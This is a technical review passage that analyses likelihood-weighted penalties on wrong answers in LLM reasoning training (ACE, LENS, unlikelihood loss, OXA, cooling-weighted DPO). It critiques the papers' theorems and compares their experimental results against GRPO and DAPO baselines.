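ACE keeps the softplus(c) part and drops the σ(c) part, which the paper calls a residual. The residual is substantial. For shifts between 1 and 3, it is 31% to 56% as large as the part that ACE keeps. The theorem states the relation as an exact identity: for very large groups, ACE's extra update is the one that would reduce R, minus the omitted part. (It is exact only if |A| is held constant as well. In reality |A| changes with the model's success rate.)

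Xu and colleagues give three reasons for not differentiating through c. First, policy-gradient methods routinely treat quantities such as the advantage as constants, even when those quantities depend on the model. Second, differentiating through c would make the size of the penalty a target of training, which they think could cause oscillation. Third, the extra gradient term would add noise, with no guarantee of a matching gain in signal.

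The worry about oscillation looks overstated. The reference model is frozen, so c can only fall if the wrong answer becomes less likely, which the rest of the penalty already encourages. Both parts of the formula multiply the same ∇π, so keeping the residual would only change the weight from softplus(c) to softplus(c) + σ(c). The multiplier would rise from 3.13 to 4.01 at c = 2, and from 1.69 to 2.19 at c = 0. This somewhat heavier penalty would increase the noise, but so would a larger α.

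### The gradient-quality theorem

Another theorem in the paper concerns the noise in the updates. Each wrong rollout contributes a gradient, and these gradients point in many directions. Let d be their average direction, and let u be how far a given rollout's gradient extends along d. Xu and colleagues define gradient quality as

Q = (average of w · u)² / (variance of w · u)

where w is the rollout's multiplier. This is a signal-to-noise ratio. The direction is a sensible one to measure, since the average update against wrong answers is also the one that makes right answers likelier.

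ACE makes the gradients of wrong rollouts larger, which increases both the signal and the variance. The theorem says that the signal grows enough for Q to rise, under these conditions:

- α is sufficiently small.
- The gradients are noisy to begin with, so that Q is below 1 under a uniform penalty.
- Errors with larger shifts tend to have gradients that are better aligned with the average direction. Formally, softplus(c) has a positive covariance with both u and u².

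The condition about noise is plausible, because gradients from single rollouts vary a lot. The argument depends mostly on the condition about alignment, which is much less obvious. That condition amounts to assuming that overconfident errors are more informative than other errors. Xu and colleagues call both conditions realistic, but they don't measure the noise or the alignment in their experiments.

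The conditions are also not quite enough. The proof needs a further inequality between the two covariances, which Xu and colleagues verify only for a model in which u is normally distributed and softplus(c) is a linear function of u. The inequality can fail in other cases. Suppose that wrong rollouts come in four equally common kinds, with u equal to 0, 1, 1 and 6, and that the last kind gets a multiplier 10% larger than the others. Both covariances are positive and Q starts at 0.73, so the stated conditions hold. But Q falls to 0.68, because the larger multiplier applies to an outlier and adds more noise than signal.

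If every wrong rollout has the same multiplier, the multiplier cancels out of Q. Any improvement must come from differences between the multipliers, and these differences may be tiny in practice.

### What dividing by length does to the weight

The examples so far used the shift for a whole answer, or for an answer short enough that length didn't matter. Over long reasoning, small changes per token add up. If each token becomes 4% more likely, the shift is about 4 for a rollout of 100 tokens and 40 for one of 1,000, giving multipliers of about 5 and 41. Without some correction, ACE would mostly penalise errors for being long.

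Xu and colleagues therefore divide the shift by the number of tokens. According to an appendix, the main experiments used the sum of the token shifts, but the experimental set-up and the sample code both include the division. Dividing fixes the problem with length, but a calculation from the published formula shows that it also removes nearly all of the selectivity.

If a wrong rollout of 500 tokens has a total shift of +20, training has made that exact text about 485 million times more likely. Another rollout of the same length with a shift of −20 has become less likely by the same factor.

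| Total shift over 500 tokens | Multiplier without division | Shift per token | Multiplier after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | 21.00 | +0.04 | 1.71 |
| −20 | 1.00 | −0.04 | 1.67 |

One of these errors is strongly overconfident by the paper's definition and the other is strongly self-correcting, but their penalties differ by only 2.4%. Near zero, softplus(c) is approximately 0.69 + c/2, so small shifts barely change the multiplier. For long rollouts with ordinary shifts, ACE increases the penalty for every wrong answer by nearly the same amount, about 69%.

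Large average shifts are hard to reach because the shift per token can't exceed the negative log of the normalised likelihood under the reference model. If that likelihood is 0.8, the multiplier can't go above 1.81, however much training has strengthened the error. To get the multiplier of 3.13 in the first table, the average token would have to become 7.4 times as likely.

Measurements of trained models also suggest that ordinary shifts are small. *Sparse but Critical* reports near-zero divergence from the base model at more than 83% of token positions after training with DAPO, and at more than 98% after a more restrictive GRPO recipe. It measured this on the trained models' own responses to competition problems. Even if each remaining token in the DAPO case had a shift of +1, which would make it 2.7 times as likely, the average shift would be 0.17 and the multiplier 1.78. Xu and colleagues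 trained different models, whose shifts could be larger, but those shifts would have to be much larger to matter.

Averaging also obscures the changes most relevant to reasoning. The Qwen Pilot Team matched the accuracy of the RLVR-trained model by replacing about 10% of the tokens as a base model wrote solutions, choosing those whose log-ratios were most negative. The other 90% dilute a rollout's average shift. Xu and colleagues mention a version of ACE that weights each token by its own shift, which would avoid this dilution, but their main experiments use one number per rollout.

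Dividing c by T also changes the decomposition theorem. The omitted term shrinks by a factor of T as well, and for the 500-token rollout with a shift of +20 it is only about 0.14% of the term that ACE keeps. The approximation becomes almost perfect, but the quantity it approximates is now roughly 0.69 · |A| times the probability of being wrong, which is not much like a KL divergence.

#### Keeping the total penalty fixed

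*SCARL* (Ke, Zhou and Wu, 2026), a later method, computes weights from the current likelihoods and rescales them to average 1 over the wrong rollouts in a group. Confident errors get a larger share of the penalty, but the total doesn't change. The same rescaling would change ACE's multipliers to 1.012 and 0.988 in a group containing only the two 500-token errors above.

SCARL also avoids near-uniform weights, by dividing each rollout's summed log-likelihood by the standard deviation within the group and then by a constant of 5. A wrong rollout that is one standard deviation more likely than another therefore gets a penalty about 22% larger, whatever the length of the rollouts. However, longer rollouts generally count as less confident.

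Ke and colleagues tested a version that uses the average log-probability per token instead of the sum. It solved 55.3% of problems within 32 attempts, compared with 57.1% for the original and 56.4% for the unweighted algorithm. This is only weak evidence against length normalisation, since changing the constant from 5 to 10 lowered the solve rate even more. It also provides little evidence about near-uniform weights, because SCARL rescales the spread in either case.

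### A rival explanation for ACE's effects

If ACE multiplies nearly every penalty by about 1.7, it mainly makes penalties larger relative to rewards. In a group of four rollouts with one right, GRPO's advantages add up to zero, but multiplying those of the wrong rollouts by 1.69 brings the sum to −1.20. Wording that appears in all four rollouts then receives a net penalty, whereas under GRPO its rewards and penalties roughly cancel.

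Changing the balance between rewards and penalties can have large effects even without weighting by confidence. Zhu and colleagues' Weighted-REINFORCE, which cuts the reward for right answers to a tenth and penalises all wrong answers equally, improved Pass@k. *EAPO* (2026) varied the weight on negative samples from 0.05 to 5 in training on open-ended questions, with the weight on positive samples fixed at 1. Larger negative weights kept the model's predictions more varied and did more to prevent collapse, but the returns diminished and training became less stable.

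Xu and colleagues attribute these same benefits to ACE's selectivity. The change in balance is much milder in ACE than in Weighted-REINFORCE, so it may not explain all of them. The ReLU version offers a partial check, because its multiplier for a shift of +0.04 is only 1.04. Running GRPO with every penalty multiplied by 1.69 would be a more direct control.

### Dependence on the reference model

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that if ACE's reference model is badly calibrated, the shift in confidence may be an unreliable sign of spurious reasoning. They suggest replacing the reference model with a moving average of recent checkpoints, but this would change what the method penalises. Suppose the probability of a short wrong answer rises from 0.1 to 0.8 early in training and then stays there. The answer's penalty multiplier remains at 3.20 with a fixed reference, but falls back to 1.69 as a moving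 average catches up, even though the model still gives the wrong answer 80% of the time.

The reference model also adds computation. The paper's sample code describes the confidence score as already available, and Xu and colleagues put ACE's overhead at less than 0.1% of training time. That holds when the algorithm already computes reference likelihoods for a KL penalty, as their GRPO set-up does. But DAPO drops the KL penalty, and Feng and colleagues also trained LENS without one. Adding ACE to such a set-up means keeping a second copy of the model and running it over every wrong rollout. This takes less computation than generating the rollouts, but it is an extra step that LENS doesn't need.

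## Likelihood weights in supervised and preference fine-tuning

Likelihood weights predate LENS and ACE, and they are also used in training on fixed datasets. Their purpose is clearer there, because how often a wrong answer appears does not depend on how likely the current model is to give it.

### The weight inside the unlikelihood loss

Supervised fine-tuning makes an example answer more likely by minimising −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to a token or an answer. The unlikelihood loss makes an unwanted one less likely by minimising −log(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is 1/(1 − p), and ∇p = p · ∇ log p, so

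∇[ −log(1 − p) ] = p/(1 − p) · ∇ log p

A uniform penalty would contribute only ∇ log p to the gradient. The unlikelihood loss multiplies this term by the odds p/(1 − p), which equal the LENS weight with D = 1.

In a softmax, one step of size 1 against a single token with probability p lowers that token's score by p and raises the other scores by a total of p, shared in proportion to their probabilities. In the earlier example, the wrong answers A and B have probabilities 0.60 and 0.10, and the right answer C has 0.30. A step against A raises C to 0.51, compared with 0.44 under a uniform penalty. A step against B lowers C only to 0.298, compared with 0.26 under a uniform penalty, so the squeezing effect almost disappears.

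Welleck and colleagues introduced the loss in 2019 to stop models repeating themselves. With greedy decoding, 44% of the four-word sequences in their baseline model's text were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. One continuation alternated between "Spanish" and "Italian" and then repeated "Portuguese" dozens of times.

"Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training" applied the loss in two ways. During ordinary training, it penalised every word that had already appeared in the passage, except the one that should come next. In a short extra phase of 1,500 updates, the model wrote its own continuations, and the loss penalised words in repeated phrases. Together, the two penalties cut the repeats to 6%, while the model's perplexity on test text rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. Crowdworkers preferred the new model's text to the baseline's in 82% of comparisons.

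### One weight per token or one per answer

Welleck and colleagues called the second use "sequence-level", but it still applies the loss to each token separately. When a verifier rejects a whole solution, p can be either the probability of each token or the likelihood of the whole sequence, and the two choices have very different effects.

The table shows how far one step of size 1 lowers the score of each token in the short answer from earlier. The tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, so the sequence likelihood is 0.36.

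| Token probability | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform penalty | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Unlikelihood on the whole answer | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Unlikelihood on each token | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The whole-answer version gives all three tokens the same weight, 0.36/0.64, or about 0.56, so it keeps the pattern of the uniform penalty, which changes the least certain token most. The per-token version reverses that pattern. In a long wrong solution, many of the near-certain tokens are routine wording or copied numbers, and these change most. A mistake that the model gave a probability of 0.01 hardly changes. If the model was nearly certain of the mistake, the loss acts strongly on it, but no more strongly than on the routine text around it.

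In the whole-answer version, the weight shrinks as the answer gets longer. A rollout of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.95, gets a weight of 0.000035, while the per-token version gives each of those tokens a weight of 19. LENS avoids both extremes by computing one weight per rollout from the normalised likelihood.

Ni, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason through Learning and Forgetting*, used the whole-answer form. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. The training solutions came from language models and classical search programs. The models were trained to imitate the correct solutions, and the unlikelihood loss penalised all the failed ones, of which there were 5 to 400 times as many.

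Ni and colleagues call the unlikelihood weight, π/(1 − π), an "adaptive penalty". On a fixed dataset, it has an advantage over a uniform penalty because it fades as π approaches zero. A uniform penalty minimises log π, which has no lower bound, so it keeps lowering the probability of an answer that the model has already stopped giving. In reinforcement learning, a uniform penalty fades too, because the model no longer samples the answer.

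The full loss weights failed solutions by α and correct ones by 1 − α, with α between 0.000001 and 0.001. Ni and colleagues kept α small because correct and failed solutions often begin with the same steps. If an opening is equally common in both sets and is treated as a complete answer, training settles where the model gives it a probability of 1 − α. The model would then use a sound opening only half the time at α = 0.5, but 99.9% of the time at α = 0.001.

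The gains on Countdown were small. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 1,000 test puzzles, averaged over sampled attempts and three training runs.

| Source of training solutions | Correct solutions only | With penalties on failed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 32.2% | 32.5% |
| Search programs | 53.1% | 54.4% |
| Both | 51.8% | 53.5% |

The source of the solutions mattered far more than the penalties. The penalties helped more when the model also had to rate partial solutions during a search. Using one such method, Tree of Thoughts, the model succeeded 28.6% of the time when trained with the penalties and 22.2% when trained without them, but the untrained model already succeeded 25% of the time.

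Ni and colleagues didn't test a uniform penalty, so their results can't show that the weight itself helps. The published formula also seems unlikely to have much effect. With α at 0.001, a failed solution with a sequence likelihood of 0.01 gets a total weight of about 0.00001, compared with 0.999 for a correct one. If the training code applied the loss to each token instead, the penalty would be far stronger.

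### Penalising only the most confident errors

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, penalise only the 50,000 wrong solutions with the lowest perplexity. Perplexity is the inverse of normalised likelihood, so these are the wrong solutions in which the model is most confident. With this hard cut-off, one of two wrong solutions with almost equal likelihoods may get a full penalty and the other none, whereas the smooth weight in LENS gives them almost equal penalties.

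The OXA method prepares a model for reinforcement learning by raising the probability of correct solutions the model is unlikely to give and lowering the probability of wrong solutions it is likely to give. The aim is for the model to start reinforcement learning with high accuracy and varied output.

The right solutions come from a public dataset of 2.6 million maths solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Nearly 2 million of these passed a verifier. From those, the researchers took 50,000 with perplexities mostly around 2.5 under the smaller of their two main models and 3.0 under the larger, equivalent to normalised likelihoods of 0.40 and 0.33.

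Pretrained models write poor solutions on their own, so to collect errors, the researchers first trained a model on a small set of DeepSeek-R1's solutions. They sampled solutions from it, kept those the verifier rejected, and measured their perplexity under the original pretrained model. The ranking therefore reflects the pretrained model's confidence and doesn't change during training.

The unlikelihood loss then applies to each token of the selected errors. The method therefore uses likelihood twice, first in the cut-off that selects whole solutions and then in the odds p/(1 − p) that weight the tokens within them. Mu and colleagues multiply this loss by 0.0001 because they expect the odds to destabilise training as p approaches 1.

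The table shows averages over six maths benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math models of two sizes, before and after reinforcement learning. Pass@k uses 128 attempts per question, or 64 on one benchmark.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@k before RL | Pass@1 after RL | Pass@k after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Random solutions | 20.2 | 64.0 | 22.7 | 62.9 |
| 1.5B | Unlikely right solutions | 26.2 | 69.0 | 28.4 | 68.2 |
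| 1.5B | The same, plus penalised errors | 25.6 | 69.4 | 29.0 | 68.8 |
| 7B | Random solutions | 35.7 | 76.6 | 37.8 | 75.8 |
| 7B | Unlikely right solutions | 38.8 | 80.6 | 41.3 | 76.6 |
| 7B | The same, plus penalised errors | 37.0 | 79.1 | 41.3 | 74.5 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the unlikely correct solutions. Before reinforcement learning, adding the penalties lowered Pass@1 in both models. After reinforcement learning, the smaller model scored 0.6 points higher with the penalties than without them on both Pass@1 and Pass@k, while the larger model had the same Pass@1 either way and a Pass@k 2.1 points lower with them. The penalties were meant to help the model explore, and they made the larger model's output more varied early in reinforcement learning, but that variety didn't lead to more solved problems.

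The smaller model's score on AIME 2025 fell and then mostly recovered as the penalty was strengthened. It was 26.7% with a multiplier of 0.0001, 15.0% with 0.0003 and 24.8% with 0.0005. A true effect of strength would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so differences between training runs may be larger than the effect of the penalties.

Mu and colleagues tested whether penalising confident errors helps at all. They did not compare this with penalising randomly chosen errors or those with the highest perplexity, so their experiment does not show whether selecting confident errors is better than selecting others.

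### Easing the penalty on unlikely answers

DPO widens the gap between the confidence shifts of the preferred and rejected answers, c_w and c_l, by minimising −log σ(β · (c_w − c_l)). Cooling-weighted DPO, the method in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, multiplies the rejected answer's shift by a weight:

loss = −log σ( β · (c_w − w · c_l) ), with w = σ( (ℓ − ℓ_floor)/τ )

Here ℓ is the rejected answer's average log-probability per token under the current model. The defaults are ℓ_floor = −3 and τ = 1. The aim is to avoid squeezing by reducing the penalty on answers that are already unlikely under the model.

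For example, two rejected answers with normalised likelihoods of 0.7 and 0.005 have average log-probabilities of −0.36 and −5.30, so their weights are σ(2.64) = 0.93 and σ(−2.30) = 0.09. The likely answer keeps nearly all its weight and the unlikely one loses about nine-tenths.

The weight also shrinks the gap that training is meant to widen, so the push against the unlikely rejected answer falls by less than nine-tenths and the push towards the preferred answer grows. For example, suppose β is 0.1, the preferred answer's shift is 0 and the rejected answer's shift is −20. Leaving out the common factor β, ordinary DPO gives both answers a push of 0.12. With the weight, the push against the rejected answer falls to 0.04 and the push towards the preferred answer rises to 0.45.

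With the default settings, the weight simplifies to

w = π̄ / (π̄ + 0.05)

The cooling weight rises quickly with likelihood at first and then flattens, whereas the LENS weight, π̄/(D − π̄), rises ever more steeply. A rejected answer with a normalised likelihood of 0.50 gets a cooling weight of 0.91, and one with a likelihood of 0.95 gets 0.95. Cooling-weighted DPO therefore gives very unlikely answers little weight but treats moderately and highly likely errors almost equally, so its success would be weak evidence on whether confident errors need heavier penalties.

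The researchers tested it on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that takes images as well as text. For each good caption of an image, GPT-4o wrote a slightly altered version to serve as the rejected answer. The table gives the main results and some ablations. CIDEr measures how closely captions match human ones on the COCO image collection. The other two columns give the percentage of questions about images answered correctly.

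| Version | CIDEr | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 128.8 | 70.2 | 84.9 |
| Ordinary DPO | 136.9 | 71.1 | 84.9 |
| Cooling-weighted DPO | 142.6 | 74.6 | 89.6 |
| … with a constant weight | 141.5 | 73.6 | 88.3 |
| … without filtering out very unlikely negatives | 137.4 | 73.4 | 87.4 |
| … without negatives in the first stage | 138.9 | 72.8 | 88.4 |

Replacing the cooling weight with a constant removes only 1.1 CIDEr points of the 5.7-point lead over ordinary DPO. This suggests that most of the gain comes from something else, although the paper calls the weight the main source. A slightly altered caption is probably still fairly likely, so most weights may already have been close to their maximum.

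Filtering out very unlikely negatives before training raises the score by 5.2 points. This is surprising because the cooling weight should already make those negatives almost harmless. Here a hard cut-off seems to be more effective than the smooth weight.

The other large contribution comes from the first stage, in which the model imitates good captions and also sees rejected ones. Removing the rejected captions from this stage lowers performance by 3.7 points. The published loss adds λ · max(0, C − n), where n is the average negative log-likelihood of the rejected captions in a batch. This term is positive only when the rejected captions are too likely, and it lowers their likelihood until n reaches C. The paper gives the opposite explanation, that the term keeps rejected captions from becoming too unlikely. If the formula is right, this stage applies a likelihood-weighted penalty with a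 threshold.

The paper's results conflict on how much the cooling weight adds, which could be about one point or about five. A constant weight of 1 makes the second stage ordinary DPO, so the ablation suggests that ordinary DPO after the same first stage scores about 141.5. Another experiment, described as exactly that comparison, gives ordinary DPO a score of 137.2.

In a further test, the rejected captions came from the model's own beam search, which looks for highly likely text. Cooling-weighted DPO scored 140.8 and ordinary DPO 135.5. The lead was about as large as with GPT-4o's captions, although the model should have assigned most of these captions a high likelihood and the weight should therefore have had little effect.

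### Plausible to a reader or likely under the model

Several studies examine which wrong answers are most useful for training a model, and they usually favour plausible ones. Plausibility is judged by a person or another model, whereas likelihood comes from the token probabilities of the model in training, so this finding should not be counted as support for likelihood weighting. The endless "Portuguese, Portuguese" was highly likely under the model that produced it, but no reader would find it plausible. A subtly flawed proof by another model may look convincing even though the model in training would almost never write it.

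Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, come closest to connecting the two. They fine-tuned two versions of the same model on multiple-choice questions, one on right answers and the other on wrong ones. To answer a new question, they scored each option by its log-likelihood under the first version minus its log-likelihood under the second. Because the second version learns to imitate wrong answers, the subtraction penalises them, although no training loss does.

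On ARC, a set of school science questions, Mistral-7B scored 60% before training, 66% after fine-tuning on right answers and 81% with the combined score. Increasing the number of wrong examples from 64 to 128 added almost 15 points. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge but gave too much probability to other plausible answers. Training on wrong answers may also have taught the model how test-writers phrase them, which would help only with questions of this kind.

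They then varied the wrong examples. Near misses were wrong options for the same question, such as "salt water" for "Which substance is a compound?" Irrelevant answers came from other science questions, and unrelated ones, such as "is playing the piano", came from a different benchmark. Near misses helped most, though even unrelated text brought accuracy to about 70%.

In another measurement, fine-tuning on right answers made them more likely but barely lowered the likelihood of the wrong options for the same question. A likely error may therefore stay almost as likely as before, which is why near misses might need a penalty of their own. But Hamdan and Yuret didn't sort the near misses by likelihood, so they can't tell whether the model learned more from the likelier ones.

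*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to write convincing wrong solutions. The training used GRPO with the usual reward reversed, so that well-formatted wrong answers earned the most. A reward model and a judge added bonuses for reasoning that looked sound. In one example, the reward model scored a convincing wrong solution at 3.34, a correct one at 3.21 and an ordinary wrong one at −3.13. The convincing wrong solutions mostly contained false facts or misapplied theorems, while the ordinary ones mostly contained errors of logic.

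DPO then used these solutions as the rejected answers, starting from models already trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores over seven benchmarks.

| Model | After RL | DPO with ordinary wrong answers | DPO with convincing wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.43 | 38.86 | 39.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.14 | 28.28 | 32.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.53 | 24.01 | 24.77 |

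Convincing errors worked better than ordinary ones in all three models, but they improved on reinforcement learning alone by only 0.2 to 0.6 points. The abstract's figure of 2.03% doesn't match any of these differences. The study is also weak evidence for likelihood weighting, because Di and colleagues did not measure how likely the trained models were to write the convincing solutions. A model based on Qwen2.5-7B wrote them all, so Llama may have been quite unlikely to produce many of them.

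A likely wrong answer isn't necessarily close to the truth either. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, took pairs of wrong answers in which one was measurably better, such as a route closer in length to the shortest one. They checked how often the answer with the higher sequence likelihood was the better of the two. The overall rate was 53% to 58% for Llama-3-8B, depending on how large a difference in likelihood they required, and about 51% for GPT-3.5. Guessing would give 50%. In a negative group, LENS favours the less likely wrong answers, and on tasks like these it would slightly more often than not favour the worse one. (LENS uses normalised likelihood, which could change these rates.)

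Some wrong answers should not be penalised. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, had Qwen3-8B write solutions to maths problems and trained other models to imitate either the right or the wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.5% on maths benchmarks with either set. On general reasoning, it scored 66.2% when trained on wrong solutions and 51.4% when trained on right ones. Across five models, those trained on wrong solutions scored 12 points higher on average on general reasoning.

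Tian and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the wrong solutions, which keeps a model from overfitting, and to the valid steps they contain. Another possible reason is that most of the maths solutions marked wrong may have been right. In Tian and colleagues' classification of the errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro put 2,599 of the 3,660 maths solutions, or 71%, in a category called "evaluation system". Di and colleagues, who reuse the categories, define this one as incorrect reference answers and failures to read the model's answer. In a second set, based on general-knowledge questions, the share was 23%, and the advantage of wrong solutions on benchmarks outside that field was only 1 to 2 points.

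Tian and colleagues also propose GLOW, a weighting scheme that trains on right and wrong solutions together and gives more weight to those whose loss has fallen least since the previous pass through the data. Like ACE, GLOW bases its weights on how much a likelihood has changed, but it makes wrong solutions more likely. Qwen2.5-7B scored 5.5% higher outside maths with GLOW than when it imitated only right solutions. If seven in ten rejected solutions are sound, a method that penalises them would mostly teach the model to avoid good reasoning.

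## Experiments comparing weighted and uniform penalties

LENS and ACE both beat GRPO in their developers' tests. Those tests don't establish that likelier errors should be penalised more heavily, because they didn't include a uniform penalty of the same total size. LENS might have won because it also learns from negative groups, which GRPO can't use, and ACE because it enlarges almost every penalty. Two later papers come closer to making the needed comparison, and their results suggest that choosing which errors to penalise more has at most a small effect on accuracy.

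### LENS against GRPO

Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Base on two mixtures of maths questions. Both contained the 7,500 training questions from MATH. One added 17,500 questions from the dataset released with DAPO, and the other added questions from Numina 1.5. Each batch held 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions. The table gives percentages on the MATH test set, with answers sampled at temperature 1.0.

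| Model | Added questions | Runs | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, LENS | Pass@16, GRPO | Pass@16, LENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DAPO | 2 | 54.09 | 56.63 | 72.70 | 75.34 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B-Base | DAPO | 2 | 67.06 | 68.59 | 82.67 | 84.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Numina | 1 | 56.88 | 58.64 | 82.80 | 83.40 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B-Base | Numina | 1 | 65.88 | 68.46 | 85.13 | 86.28 |

LENS scored higher in all four comparisons, and also at k = 2, 4 and 8. The gains were larger on the hardest questions, where LENS kept improving after GRPO had levelled off. This fits the idea that negative groups supply useful signal, since hard questions produce most of them.

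The evidence that LENS makes the models' answers more varied is weaker. Greater variety should help most at large k. With the DAPO questions, the gain was only slightly larger at k = 16 than at k = 1. With the Numina questions, it shrank from 1.8 to 0.6 points for Llama and from 2.6 to 1.2 for Qwen, although Feng and colleagues cite these runs as a sign of greater diversity. They also give no scores for the untrained models, so we can't tell from their tables whether LENS prevents the loss of rarely solved questions that RLVR sometimes causes.

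The choice of training questions affected Llama's Pass@16 more than the choice of algorithm did. After GRPO, the score was ten points higher with the Numina questions than with the DAPO ones, a difference about four times the largest gain from LENS. The paper doesn't explain this difference.

### What the LENS ablation separates

LENS changes the rewards of wrong rollouts in both mixed and negative groups. Feng and colleagues applied each change alone to see which mattered, using Llama and the Numina mixture. Each row comes from a single run, so these figures shouldn't be combined with the two-run averages above.

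| Version | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 56.88 | 72.08 | 82.80 |
| LENS in mixed groups only | 57.42 | 73.08 | 83.20 |
| LENS in negative groups only | 58.14 | 73.46 | 83.40 |
| LENS in both | 58.64 | 73.98 | 83.40 |

Of the LENS and ACE results, the mixed-groups row comes closest to a clean test of weighting. In these groups, GRPO's usual normalisation keeps the total penalty on wrong rollouts almost unchanged, so weighting changes only how the penalty is divided among those rollouts.

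That version gained 0.54 points at k = 1, but its weights vary very little. If half of a group of 16 is right and one wrong rollout has a normalised likelihood 10% below that of the others, its penalty is only about 2% smaller than theirs. A half-point gain from such small changes, in one run, could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues report an interval of ±1.1 points over five runs with the same Llama model, which implies that two single runs of one algorithm typically differ by about a point. Their test set was smaller, so this is only a rough guide to the noise here.

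Negative groups contributed more, with a gain of 1.26 points, but this gain comes from comparing LENS with a method that gets no signal from those groups. Early in training, about 14 of the 32 questions in each of GRPO's batches produced negative groups, so a method that learns from them has more data per batch, whatever weights it uses. Feng and colleagues mention several other ways to use negative groups, including Nan and colleagues' imaginary right answer, but didn't test any of them. Their result supports using negative groups, but doesn't show whether likelihood is a good guide to which wrong answers to discourage.

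### ACE against GRPO and DAPO

Xu and colleagues trained three models on the DAPO questions, with eight rollouts per question. They added ACE to GRPO and to DAPO, and kept the training recipe the same within each model. The results on MATH-500, a 500-question subset of the MATH test set, are averages over five training runs with 95% confidence intervals. The AIME 2025 results have no intervals.

| Model and training | MATH-500, k = 1 | MATH-500, k = 32 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 32 |
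|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B**, untrained | 63.0 | 93.5 | 6.3 | 26.7 |
| GRPO | 73.4 ± 0.8 | 91.3 ± 0.5 | 10.5 | 33.7 |
| GRPO with ACE | 74.2 ± 0.7 | 94.3 ± 0.4 | 11.2 | 36.4 |
| DAPO | 74.5 ± 1.0 | 94.6 ± 0.6 | 11.5 | 37.1 |
| DAPO with ACE | 75.1 ± 0.8 | 96.1 ± 0.5 | 11.7 | 38.6 |
| **Qwen3-8B-Base**, untrained | 60.2 | 90.6 | 5.1 | 19.6 |
| GRPO | 69.4 ± 0.9 | 88.6 ± 0.7 | 9.7 | 29.8 |
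| GRPO with ACE | 70.1 ± 0.7 | 91.1 ± 0.5 | 10.5 | 32.4 |
| DAPO | 70.8 ± 1.0 | 90.4 ± 0.8 | 11.1 | 33.1 |
| DAPO with ACE | 71.2 ± 0.9 | 91.6 ± 0.7 | 11.2 | 34.4 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct**, untrained | 48.1 | 84.8 | 0.2 | 10.8 |
| GRPO | 52.9 ± 1.1 | 79.3 ± 0.8 | 0.2 | 7.0 |
| GRPO with ACE | 54.1 ± 1.1 | 81.5 ± 0.9 | 0.3 | 8.2 |
| DAPO | 54.3 ± 1.0 | 80.4 ± 0.9 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| DAPO with ACE | 55.4 ± 1.1 | 82.1 ± 0.9 | 0.2 | 7.1 |

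On MATH-500 at k = 32, ACE scored 2.2 to 3.0 points higher than GRPO and 1.2 to 1.7 higher than DAPO, differences too large to be noise between runs. At k = 1, ACE was ahead in all six comparisons, but by only 0.4 to 1.2 points, and each difference is smaller than its margin of error. On AIME 2025, every gain at k = 32 was less than 3.3 points, the value of one problem.

Switching from GRPO to DAPO helped about as much as adding ACE. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO without ACE scored 94.6% at k = 32, and GRPO with ACE scored 94.3%. DAPO filters groups, loosens the limit on how far one update can raise an unlikely token's probability, and averages the loss over tokens, but it doesn't weight errors by confidence. Evidently, several changes to GRPO can recover the same lost performance.

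Xu and colleagues describe ACE as expanding the model's "reasoning boundary". On MATH-500 at k = 32, GRPO with ACE beat the untrained model for the two Qwen models, but only by 0.8 and 0.5 points, or about four and two to three questions out of 500. GRPO lowered Llama's Pass@32 from 84.8% to 79.3%, and adding ACE recovered only 2.2 of those 5.5 points. With eight or more attempts per question, the untrained Llama beat every trained version. It also did so on AIME 2025 at every k above 1, though Llama solves so few of those problems that the comparison is weak evidence.

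### Varying the strength and shape of the ACE weight

Xu and colleagues also varied α, the constant that sets the strength of the weighting, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. The second column below gives the calculated multiplier for an error whose likelihood hasn't changed. After division by length, nearly every error in a long rollout gets a multiplier close to this value.

| α | Multiplier at a shift of zero | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
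|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (GRPO) | 1.00 | 73.4 | 91.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 73.5 | 91.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 73.8 | 93.2 |
| 1 | 1.69 | 74.2 | 94.3 |
| 2 | 2.39 | 73.5 | 93.5 |
| 5 | 4.47 | 72.4 | 92.0 |

Performance rises and then falls as α grows. This could be because penalties have a best overall size or because selective weighting helps only up to a point, and the sweep doesn't show which. The best α was also found on the benchmark used for the main results, which may slightly inflate the score of the model trained with it.

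At k = 32, GRPO scored 91.3%, ACE with ReLU scored 93.1%, and ACE with softplus scored 94.3%. Using ACE with ReLU accounted for 1.8 points of the 3.0-point gain over GRPO, and replacing ReLU with softplus added the other 1.2.

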